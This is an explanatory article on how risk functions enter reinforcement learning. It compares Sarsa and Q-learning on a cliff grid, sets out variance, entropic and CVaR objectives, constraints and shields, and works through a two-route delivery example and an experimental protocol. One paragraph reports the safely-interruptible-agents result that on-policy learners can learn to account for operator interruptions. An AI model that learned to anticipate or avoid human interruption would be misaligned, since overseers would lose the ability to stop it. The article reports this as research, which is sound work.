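# Risk in reinforcement learning: part of the objective, or only a guide to exploration?

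## Where risk can enter a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The errors can be expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, which nobody can let crash thousands of times in the real world. Researchers therefore often train a risk function alongside the estimate of reward. It predicts how dangerous a state or an action is, such as the chance of a crash in the next few seconds.

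A designer with a risk function has to decide where to use it. It can be part of the objective, so that the program trades reward against danger in everything it learns. Or it can influence only which actions the program tries during training, leaving the estimates of reward unchanged. Both designs can prevent crashes during training, but the resulting programs may behave differently afterwards.

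### A robot at a cliff edge

A robot moves on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. In reinforcement learning, the robot is called the agent, the square it stands on is the state, and the moves up, down, left and right are its actions. Every step earns a reward of −1, but a step onto a cliff square earns −100 instead and puts the robot back at the start. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which here is one trip to the goal. Most tasks discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, but here γ is 1.

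A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function, $Q(s,a)$, is the learned estimate of the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. The best route follows the edge, going one step up, eleven to the right and one down, for a return of −13. A robot that climbs to the top row first needs 17 steps.

At first the robot has no useful values, so it has to explore. The standard rule is ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest Q with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. In this task ε is usually 0.1. The behaviour policy is the rule that chooses actions while the robot collects training data. The final policy is the one evaluated or deployed afterwards, typically the same rule without the random moves.

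After each step the robot has a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Q-learning uses them like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Sarsa, whose name abbreviates state–action–reward–state–action, uses this instead:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Both rules move $Q(s,a)$ a fraction α of the way towards a learning target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ only in how they estimate the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in $s'$, whether or not the robot goes on to take it. Sarsa uses the value of the action $a'$ that the behaviour policy chose, and one time in ten that action is random. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, because it learns the value of the behaviour policy,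 random moves included. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns the value of the greedy policy from data that the behaviour policy collected.

In the cliff example, this one term determines the route. Suppose the robot walks along the row directly above the drop. It moves at random with probability 0.1, and one random move in four goes down, so each step has a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten squares, the chance of falling is roughly 22% per crossing, and the expected loss is more than 20 points, compared with four points for the detour along the top row.

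Sarsa's targets include those falls. Whenever $a'$ happens to be a random step down, the very low value of stepping off the cliff reduces the value of the move that brought the robot to the edge. Over many visits, the estimated values of the squares near the edge drop, and the robot learns to walk through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's targets exclude the falls because they use the maximum over next actions. A robot on an edge square could always step right, so the target uses the value of stepping right. Q-learning records the −100 only for the action of stepping off.

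With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the better route but keeps falling off while following it, so it collects less reward per training episode than Sarsa. The example contains no risk function. Sarsa's caution is a correct response to the robot's own random moves, so if ε shrinks gradually to zero, both rules end on the edge path.

### Four things that go by the name of risk

The word "risk" refers to several quantities in this literature, and a method that lowers one can leave another unchanged. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) defines a risk measure as any function that assigns a number to a random quantity, given some attitude to risk, and adds that the meaning of "risk" depends on the function chosen.

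One candidate measure of risk is the spread of returns, usually their variance. A robot that explores along the edge gets about −13 on a good trip and worse than −100 on a bad one, so its returns vary a lot. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists several problems with variance. Penalizing it discourages lucky outcomes as much as unlucky ones, and it can understate rare but severe events.

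Risk can also enter through a measure that considers only the worst outcomes, either the single worst or the average of the worst few per cent, called conditional value-at-risk. In an example that García and Fernández take from Heger, one policy has an expected return one point higher than its rival's but a worst case 266 points lower. A learner that maximises expected return picks the first policy, while a worst-case learner picks the rival.

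A simpler measure of risk is the probability that an episode ends in a state someone has labeled an error, such as a crash or a bankruptcy. Geibel and Wysotzki, whose work the survey covers, learn this probability like a value function, from a second signal that equals 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. García and Fernández point out that the learner has to visit the error states repeatedly before the estimate is reliable.

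A policy whose return has low variance can still have a high chance of catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki show this with a grid world in which the agent moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and entering an error state ends the episode. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, because the return hardly varies when nearly every episode ends with no reward. The worst-case criterion also fails to distinguish these policies, since all policies share the same worst outcome.

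Ignorance is a different source of risk. The robot has no data on whether a square it has never entered is safe. Ignorance of the environment is usually called epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduce it. Chance in the environment itself is called aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the robot collects. Gusts of wind at the cliff edge are aleatoric, because a thousand more crossings would improve the estimate of how often they occur without making them any rarer. García and Fernández make nearly the same distinction between "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty. *R2L* (2025) uses the word "risk" for both, describing it as variability that comes either from randomness in the process or from uncertainty about the true state of the world.

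Putting them together hides a conflict, because ignorance is also the reason to explore. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) proposes an objective that scores the expected best of several sampled actions, which favours actions whose value the learner does not yet know. Rmax, an older method in the 2015 survey, assigns unknown states the highest possible value. Other researchers in the same survey treat unknown states as dangerous and hand control to a teacher when the agent reaches one. The same estimate of ignorance can therefore serve as a bonus or a penalty, and an agent that uses it only as a penalty never learns that a state it avoided was safe.

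The standard cliff task doesn't fit either kind of uncertainty very well. Its moves are deterministic, and after a few hundred episodes the robot has plenty of data on where the drop is. The remaining danger comes from ε, the probability that the robot explores by choosing a random action.

### Four places where a risk function can act

The most direct place is the reward or the learning target. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward of unsafe actions, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safe autonomous systems, describes as one common approach. Or the reward stays as it is and the target changes. Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, for example, alters exactly the term that separates Q-learning from Sarsa, and replaces the maximum with a blend of best and worst:

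$$r + \gamma\,[(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')]$$

At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at β = 1 the learner assumes the worst at every step. Gaskett tested a fully pessimistic learner in a cliff world with random moves and found that its pessimism could do more harm than good.

García and Fernández have three objections to transforming values in this way. The policy may become too pessimistic. The transformed value may miss the danger, since an action can have high long-term value and still be fatal in the short term. And the transformation loses the true long-term value of the actions. The last objection matters most for comparing the two designs, because once danger and reward are combined in a single number, nobody can subtract the danger to see what the robot would do without it.

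A constraint keeps the two numbers apart, at least on paper. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$ next to the reward, for example 1 for entering an unsafe state, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit $d$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, show how a common solution method brings the penalty back. It gives the cost a price λ and trains on the reward

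$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

while it raises λ whenever the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is slack. For any fixed λ this is just a penalised reward. The designer has specified how much danger to allow instead of how much to charge for it, which is often easier to justify, but the value function of the penalised problem still mixes the two.

Risk can also enter only through the choice of actions during training. Gehring and Precup keep a running score $C(s,a)$ of how controllable each action is. The score falls when the rewards and values that follow an action keep differing from the learner's predictions. During training the agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + w\,C(s,a)$, where $w$ sets the weight of the score. The objective is still the ordinary expected return. Law's method combines a risk estimate with $Q$ in a similar way and uses the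 result to set the probability of each action. García and Fernández, whose 2015 survey covers both methods, see the same main drawback in each. The scores are themselves learned, so they offer little protection in the early steps, when the agent has the least experience. A designer can avoid this with outside knowledge, such as a teacher who takes over or a hand-built list of forbidden moves.

The last place risk can enter is the choice of actions in deployment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reviews shielding, a method that checks actions at run time and can guarantee safety if its model of the system is correct. In Kushwaha and colleagues' driving example, the policy proposes steering and acceleration, and a filter ensures that the executed action keeps the car a minimum distance from obstacles. Such a filter can run in training, in deployment, or in both. If it runs only in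 deployment, it changes what the car does without changing what the policy has learned.

### The 2015 classification and its later use

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning into two families. One changes the optimality criterion, the quantity the learner maximises, and includes worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives. The other keeps the criterion and changes how the learner explores, using either outside knowledge or a risk measure. This division is close to the one between risk as part of the objective and risk as a guide to exploration.

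The survey's two families overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge. Changing the criterion also changes exploration, because the learner acts differently while it trains. Constraints could belong to either family, since the learner still maximises expected return, but they put constraints under the criterion because adding one transforms the problem. The survey also has no separate category for a filter that acts only in deployment.

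The two families also mostly have different goals. According to García and Fernández, most work on the criterion aims for a safe policy at the end of training and places little weight on accidents during training, while most work on exploration aims to avoid those accidents. A comparison that scores both families on only one of these goals will therefore tend to favour the family designed for it.

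Recent surveys cite the division but organise their material differently. Kushwaha and colleagues restate it in full, then turn to constraints, which they call the "prevalent formalism" of recent years. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, cover methods that use safety certificates from control theory. They sort these methods by the type of certificate and by its role in the algorithm, such as reward shaping, part of the value function, a term in the loss or a filter on actions. This scheme is finer than the 2015 division and closer to the four places above. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments*, classifies methods by how they stay safe while the environment changes. Research papers still use the old division as shorthand. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement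 Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) names the same two approaches and gives constrained problems as the typical case of one and shielding as the typical case of the other.

### Which places change the final policy?

None of these schemes settles which of the four places where risk can enter changes the final policy, or whether anyone wants that change. Answering this by experiment requires decoupling, meaning training that lets a designer switch risk on or off independently in the behaviour policy and in the objective.

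The effect of risk on the final policy is fairly easy to determine in three of the places it can enter. A penalty or a constraint changes the final policy by design, as long as it is strong enough. A deployment filter changes the robot's actions but not its learned values. Risk in the choice of training actions is harder to assess, because it can affect what the robot learns even though it isn't part of the objective. In Sarsa, it does this through the learning target, which depends on the behaviour policy's next action. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on that action, but the behaviour policy still decides which states and actions the data include, so a robot that never goes near the edge learns nothing reliable about it.

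Whether the change is desirable depends on the source of the danger. If the robot's random moves are the only hazard and deployment removes them, a final policy that still climbs to the top row wastes four points on every trip. If the hazard is a wind that keeps blowing after training, both Sarsa and Q-learning already account for it, because its gusts are part of the environment and every fall in the data carries a 100-point penalty. Maximizing ordinary expected return will then keep the robot exactly as far from the edge as that penalty justifies. To keep it further away, a designer has to change the objective or the penalty.

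## A worked example with four combinations of behaviour and objective

In every episode, a robot delivers a parcel to the same address by one of two routes. This example shows how the behaviour policy and the objective can each determine what the robot does after training. The short route runs along a ledge. Its reward is 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls and gets −50, so the mean is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. The long route always gives a reward of 6.

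The risk function $F$ gives each route's probability of a fall, which is 0.05 for the short route and 0 for the long one. In this example, $F$ is accurate and the robot has it from the start. A designer who wants fewer falls subtracts $40F$ from the value of each route. This lowers the short route's value from 7 to 5, so the long route now ranks first. Any weight above 20 would reverse the ranking. The mean of 7 already includes the −50 for each fall, so subtracting $40F$ counts falls a second time and raises the effective penalty for each one to 90, which makes sense only if −50 understates the harm.

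### Four combinations

The robot can use the penalised values when it chooses routes during training, when it settles on a final policy, or both. The final policy is greedy, while the behaviour policy uses Boltzmann choice, which favours the better route without excluding the other:

$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_S - v_L)/T}}$$

Here $v_S$ and $v_L$ are the values of the short and long routes, and the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature the robot takes each route about half the time, and at a low temperature it almost always takes the route with the higher value.

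Suppose for now that the robot already has the true values and that $T$ is 1. With plain values, the short route is worth 1 more than the other route, and the robot takes it 73% of the time. With penalised values, it is worth 1 less, and the robot takes it 27% of the time. One in twenty trips on the short route ends in a fall, so the robot falls about 37 times per 1,000 episodes with plain values and about 13 times with penalised values.

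| Behaviour policy uses | Final policy uses | Falls per 1,000 training episodes | Final route | Final mean return | Falls per 1,000 episodes after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain values | plain values | 37 | short | 7 | 50 |
| plain values | penalised values | 37 | long | 6 | 0 |
| penalised values | plain values | 13 | short | 7 | 50 |
| penalised values | penalised values | 13 | long | 6 | 0 |

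In this table, the final route depends only on the objective, and the behaviour policy affects only the number of falls during training. A robot with penalised behaviour and a plain objective falls on 13 trips per thousand during training and 50 per thousand afterwards, because the penalty affects only its choices during training and the final policy always takes the short route. With plain behaviour and a penalised objective, the robot falls on 37 trips per thousand during training and never afterwards.

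### What the usual comparison leaves open

A common experiment compares a learner that uses no risk function with one that uses it in both its behaviour and its objective. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps. They multiplied that prediction by a weight (40 in one toy problem) and subtracted the result from the Q-learning target. Their agent also used the penalised values to choose its training actions. They compared it with an ordinary deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network as the value function, so the two agents differed in both behaviour and objective. This is a reasonable test of whether the whole method works, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed to the improvement.

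In the two-route example, the same comparison sets the first row of the table against the last. Training falls drop from 37 to 13, later falls drop from 50 to 0, and the final return drops from 7 to 6. Let $J(b,o)$ be the final mean return, where $b$ is 1 if the behaviour policy uses the penalty, $o$ is 1 if the objective does, and each is 0 otherwise. The change in final return then splits into two parts:

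$$J(1,1) - J(0,0) = [J(1,0) - J(0,0)] + [J(1,1) - J(1,0)]$$

The first bracket is a data effect, since the objective stays the same and the final policy changes only because of the training data. The second is an objective effect, since the data stay the same and the objective changes. The usual comparison measures only the sum of the two effects. In the table, the data effect is 0 and the objective effect is −1.

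An ablation in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) has the same four-way layout. It uses one safety signal in both safety learning and action selection, in only one of them, or in neither, and compares how safely the agent explores. The two uses can interfere with each other. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a single signal in the optimisation and in a shield on actions. Using both gave the fewest violations early on, but the shield alone had lower peak risk and fewer later violations.

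### When the data decide the route

The result above depends on the robot having the true values, but a real learner starts without them. Suppose that both values start at 0, that the robot records the average payoff of each route, and that the temperature is 0.1. The penalised behaviour policy begins with a score of −2 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so it picks the short route with a probability of about two in a billion. As the robot takes the long route, the recorded value of that route rises to 6, and the gap between the scores widens to 8. In practice the robot never tries the short route. Its recorded value is still 0 when training ends, so the greedy policy takes the long route even though its objective does not include risk.

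A low temperature makes this worse but isn't the only cause. After its first long trip, the same learner at temperature 1 would try the short route about once in 3,000 episodes. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) found a similar gap in a grid world with slippery squares. Where the risk rule kept the agent out of some states entirely, many actions in those states still had equal values after training.

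The low-temperature case also shows that the usual comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose a plain run tries the short route first and stays on it. Its data contain no long trips, so the long route still has a value of 0. Both objectives then lead to the short route, which has a value of 7 under one and 5 under the other. On the data from penalised behaviour, both objectives lead to the long route. As in the table, the final return falls from 7 to 6 between no risk anywhere and risk everywhere, but here the data effect is −1 and the objective effect is 0.

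Both of these datasets have poor coverage, meaning that they leave out actions that matter for the final policy. Plain behaviour often has the same problem. Half of the plain runs take the long route first, and at this temperature they never leave it. Of the others, 23% have a fall within the first five short trips, which brings the average below 0 and sends the robot to the long route for good. Including later falls, about 64% of plain runs end on the long route without any risk function. The penalty in the behaviour policy raises that to practically 100%, so an experimenter who ran each version once could easily see no difference.

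Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove a result of this kind for ε-greedy learners. Suppose a riskless action and several risky ones have the same mean and symmetric payoffs, and ε shrinks slowly to zero. The probability that the learner chooses the riskless action then approaches 1. After a bad payoff, the learner tries a risky action less often, so it gets less data to correct its low estimate. The preference can last for a while even when the risky action is better on average, as the short route is. One of their corrections gives more weight to payoffs from actions the learner was unlikely to choose. The other adds a bonus to each action's average payoff, proportional to $\sqrt{\log t / N}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $N$ is how often the learner has tried the action. An action's bonus grows until the learner tries it again.

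Researchers on human and organisational learning call this the hot stove effect, a name from Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). It can occur even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) gives an example with normally distributed payoffs of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. A bad start keeps more weight because fewer later samples dilute it. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

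Even in the favourable case at temperature 1, coverage matters in a finite dataset. In 1,000 episodes, penalised behaviour collects about 269 short trips and plain behaviour about 731. If the short route's average comes out below 6, a plain objective wrongly prefers the long route. The chance of this is about 13% with 269 short trips and under 3% with 731.

A lack of data can also keep an agent from meeting a risk-averse objective. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a maze with a short path, where a guard may appear and cause a high cost, and a long path with a fixed, acceptable cost. A risk-averse agent should take the long path. When the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither path and never reached the goal. According to the paper, cautious exploration had led it to overestimate the long path's cost. A second risk-averse agent,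 which explored optimistically, found the long path. Testing only the first agent would have made risk aversion look worse than it is.

### Routes with several steps

With one decision per episode, it matters little whether a penalty is in the learning target or in the choice rule. It matters more when a route has several steps. If the short route has three steps, with the whole 5% chance of a fall on the last one, a penalty in the target lowers the value of the last step from 7 to 5. The target for the second step is the value of the best next action, so it also drops to 5, and so does the target for the first. The short route therefore has a lower value at its start, where the robot can still choose the long way round.

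If the same penalty affects only the choice of actions, it does not change the values of earlier steps. The risk function is 0 at the first step because no falls happen there, so the robot sets off along the ledge 73% of the time, as it would without a risk rule. The rule acts only at the last step, when the only alternative may be to turn back. A risk function that looks further ahead reduces this problem, which is why Law used a two-step version.

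A risk function that looks several steps ahead can penalise the same danger more than once in the learning target. If $F$ is 0.05 at all three steps because a fall is near, the penalty applies three times and the value of the short route drops to 1. Lipton and colleagues trained their model to predict catastrophes within 5 steps in one toy problem and 20 in another, so their penalty depends on how long the agent stays near danger as well as on how likely a catastrophe is. A weight of 40 therefore has different effects in different tasks or with different risk functions.

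When a task has several steps and learning is on-policy, risk in the behaviour policy can also affect the learned values. Suppose the robot must first choose between walking to the junction where the two routes split and handing the parcel to a courier for a certain reward of 6.5. No reward includes a penalty, and the data cover every action in every state. Q-learning values the junction at 7, whichever behaviour policy collected the data, so under its final policy the robot walks to the junction.

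Sarsa values the junction by the route the behaviour policy takes from it. At temperature 1, the junction is worth 0.73 × 7 + 0.27 × 6, or about 6.73, under plain behaviour, and the robot still walks on. Under penalised behaviour it is worth about 6.27, so the final policy hands over the parcel. More data would not correct this as long as the behaviour policy stayed the same.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, prove a version of this difference for robots that a human operator can interrupt. They treat interruptions as a rule imposed on behaviour, and show that Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the uninterrupted task, while ordinary Sarsa can learn to take the interruptions into account. The Q-learning result requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. Always interrupting in some situations can prevent that, so they let the probability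 of interruption approach one slowly. Whether the agent keeps trying every action also separates the clean table from the low-temperature failure. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a form of Sarsa also ignores such rules if its update samples the next action from the learned policy instead of using the executed action.

### A test protocol

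Filling in all four cells takes care, because changing a learner's objective while it is still collecting data also changes the data. In a toy problem in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019), every risk-averse update reduced exploration. An experimenter can avoid this by collecting the data before training the final policies.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, provide a model for this. They collected datasets with nine exploration methods that used no task reward, labelled each dataset with different rewards, and trained policies on the results without further contact with the environment. They argue that splitting the problem this way makes it easier to isolate the effect of each component. From a single dataset, they nearly solved both standing and walking for a simulated walker. Applied to risk, the procedure looks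 like this:

1. Run two learners that both record plain values. One uses them to choose actions, and the other subtracts the penalty when it chooses. Log every state, reward and accident, with both the intended and the executed action, and repeat with many random seeds.
2. Make two copies of each dataset, one with the plain reward and one with the penalised reward.
3. Train a new policy on each copy with the same off-policy algorithm. This avoids the leak through Sarsa's target.
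4. Test each policy with the risk rule on and with it off.

For each combination, the experimenter reports the accidents during training, the final return and the final accident rate. The final return has to use the plain reward for all four combinations, or the penalty will lower the scores of the penalised policies only. Reporting how often each dataset includes the risky action also helps, since it shows whether a data effect comes from poor coverage.

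All four policies need to be trained from scratch on the logs, including the two whose objective matches the behaviour that collected the data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical networks on Atari games. One network played, and both learned from its data in the same order. The passive network, which didn't play, usually did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. If an experimenter kept the original learners for two of the combinations and trained only the other two from logs, the disadvantage of passive learning could look like an effect of risk. More random behaviour narrowed the gap, which is another reason to check coverage. Some algorithms, such as the one in *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023), also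 train a separate final policy from logged data, but they do so to get a better policy rather than to find out what made it better.

The tests need enough episodes for rare accidents to appear. A policy that always takes the short route has a 60% chance of completing ten test episodes without a fall. In 1,000 episodes it falls about 50 times, and its average return is usually within 1 point of the true mean of 7.

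The last switch, the risk rule during testing, can hide the effects of the other two. With the rule on, the robot subtracts 2 from the short route's value before it acts. In the example at temperature 1, even with a plain objective, the short route is then worth 5 and the long route 6, so all four policies take the long route and never fall. With the rule off, the two policies with a plain objective take the short route and fall on one trip in twenty.

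## Theory of a risk-aware objective

The two-route example put risk into the objective by subtracting a multiple of the chance of a fall. Most of the theory instead leaves the rewards unchanged and scores the probability distribution of the return $R$ by something other than its mean.

### Four objectives

The simplest of these scores is the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

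The short route has a mean of 7 and a variance of 171, while the long route always yields 6, so a modest λ is enough to reverse the choice. But the variance penalty also applies to lucky outcomes, which García and Fernández criticise, and this can give absurd results. A third route that yields 6 on nine trips in ten and 206 on the tenth is never worse than the long route, yet at λ = 0.01 it scores −10 and the long route scores 6. Variance can also be low where danger is high, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) gives a starker example of a gambler who bets a dollar at a time and whose returns vary least when ruin is close.

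The exponential utility, or entropic risk measure, avoids the first problem, because improving an outcome never lowers the score:

$$\rho_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

A larger β means more risk aversion (some papers reverse the sign). For small β, the score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.02, this approximation gives the short route a score of 5.3, but the actual score is about 4.5, because the exponential gives a rare outcome of −50 more weight than the variance does.

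Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of episodes (α here is the size of the tail, not a learning rate). In the worst tenth of trips on the short route, half end in a fall and half pay 10, so the average is −20. Algorithms usually work with an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)_+\big] \Big\}$$

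Here $b$ is a target and $(b-R)_+$ is the shortfall below it, or 0 if the return reaches the target. The best target for the short route is 10. The average shortfall is then 0.05 × 60 = 3, so the result is again 10 − 30 = −20.

| Objective | Setting | Short route | Long route | Long route wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | none | 7 | 6 | never |
| Mean minus λ × variance | λ = 0.01 | 5.3 | 6 | λ is above about 0.006 |
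| Entropic risk | β = 0.02 | 4.5 | 6 | β is above about 0.01 |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | −20 | 6 | α is below 0.75 |

The fourth objective is the constraint from the first section:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

Let $C$ be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and let the cap be 0.02 falls per trip. The best policy takes the short route on 40% of trips, for a mean return of 6.4. The penalty per fall that corresponds to this cap is 20, the weight at which the penalised robot switches routes. At that penalty, both routes have the same expected penalised return, so a penalty alone cannot determine the 40% mix.

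### Why more data do not undo the change

Better exploration would have corrected the policy changes caused by poor coverage, but it does not remove those caused by a risk-aware objective. After a million trips on each route, the robot's estimate of each route's return distribution is almost exact. The short route's mean is 7 and its entropic score is 4.5, and both are correct. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so no amount of data will make the two numbers equal.

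Whether the designer should want the lower score depends on how much harm a bad outcome does. For a company with thousands of deliveries and replaceable robots, the mean is nearly all that matters, as long as −50 accounts for all the harm from a fall. The mean matters less when one bad trip is unacceptable however good the others are. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) mentions a car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small chance of collision, and a treatment that improves average outcomes while harming a minority of patients. In such cases, a final policy that gives up some mean return is what the designer intended.

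### Which objectives allow a step-by-step update

Q-learning can update one step at a time because expectations obey a Bellman equation. The value of an action is the expected reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. The update doesn't depend on how the learner reached the current state.

Entropic risk has a similar equation, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Without discounting, and with a fixed reward for each action, it is

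$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[e^{-\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}\Big]$$

Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, trace this to what economists call the independence property. If one distribution of returns scores higher than another, it still scores higher after both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion. The best plan from any later state is therefore also part of the best plan from the start. On the three-step version of the short route, where only the last step is dangerous, the score of 4.5 passes back to the first step unchanged, whereas a risk function covering several future steps counted the same fall three times.

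Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, turn this equation into a form of Q-learning. Let δ be the usual error, $r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, and η the step size. The update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta\delta}\big)$$

Bad surprises therefore move the estimate further than good ones of the same size. At β = 0.02, an error of −60 moves it 3.3 times as far as an error of +60. Su and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal risk-averse values in undiscounted tasks that eventually end, if those values are finite. Like ordinary Q-learning, the method is off-policy, so a designer could combine this cautious objective with a bold behaviour policy, or the reverse.

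The condition that the values are finite can fail even when the expected return is finite. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends after each step with probability 0.1. The expected return is −10, but the entropic score is minus infinity once β reaches about 0.105, because the exponential weight on long episodes then grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks. Su and colleagues also give an algorithm for entropic value-at-risk, which adds $\log(\alpha)/\beta$ to the entropic score and takes the highest result over all β. This measure stays finite at every risk level and approximates CVaR closely.

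CVaR of the whole return has no such equation. An example adapted from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows why. The agent first takes a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. If it fails, the agent can gamble again on the same terms or accept a sure 0.01. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.1.

At the start, planning to take the second chance is clearly better. Both chances fail in only 4% of episodes, so 60% of the worst tenth are wins and its average is 0.6. With the sure payment, 20% of episodes end with 0.01, so the worst tenth averages 0.01. But an agent that recalculates CVaR after the first failure faces a 20% chance of getting nothing from the second. The worst tenth of the remaining outcomes is now all zeros, so the agent drops its plan and takes the 0.01, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

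Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, define time consistency as the absence of this problem: a policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal at every later decision. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, set out the consequence. Under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure must have a nested form, in which the agent applies a one-step risk measure to the next reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of everything after it. For CVaR this gives

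$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

This equation is convenient, but it doesn't optimise the CVaR of the whole return. In the gamble, nested CVaR gives the second chance a score of 0, so the agent takes the sure payment and gets a whole-return CVaR of 0.01 instead of 0.6. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that, in general, the nested form compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step. With three independent random steps and α = 0.1, the score can depend on one episode in a thousand. According to Lim and Malik, nested CVaR can also be too optimistic.

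To optimise CVaR of the whole return, the agent has to know how much reward it has collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that one extra state variable is enough, a running budget that records how far the agent still is from its target. In the gamble the target is 1, and the agent still needs 1 after a failed first chance. The average shortfall is then 0.2 if it takes the second chance and 0.99 if it takes the sure payment, so it takes the second chance, as planned. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the current state and the reward so far also suffice for a broader class of objectives that weight the quantiles of the return.

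Learning with the budget is harder than planning with it. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no signal until the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues show that it has another flaw, since the only bounded value function that solves its Bellman equation is zero everywhere. Their alternative rewards the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall. The optimal policy is the same, but repeated updates now converge from any bounded starting values. They also give a Q-learning version that rounds the budget to a grid and learns policies for every α in a single run.

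Of the other two objectives, expected cost is much easier to handle than variance. Expected cost is an expectation with an ordinary Bellman equation, which is partly why constraints are so popular. For variance, Di Castro and colleagues cite a result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that maximising expected return under a cap on the variance of the return can be NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

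### Risk measures on learned return distributions

Distributional reinforcement learning falls between putting risk in the objective and putting it in action choice. The agent learns the distribution $Z(s,a)$ of returns that may follow each action, instead of the expected return. It can then apply any risk measure to that distribution when it chooses an action. Dabney and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018. It requires no penalty or budget, and almost no new code.

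The risk measure still affects what the agent learns, because the target depends on the action that the measure picks in the next state:

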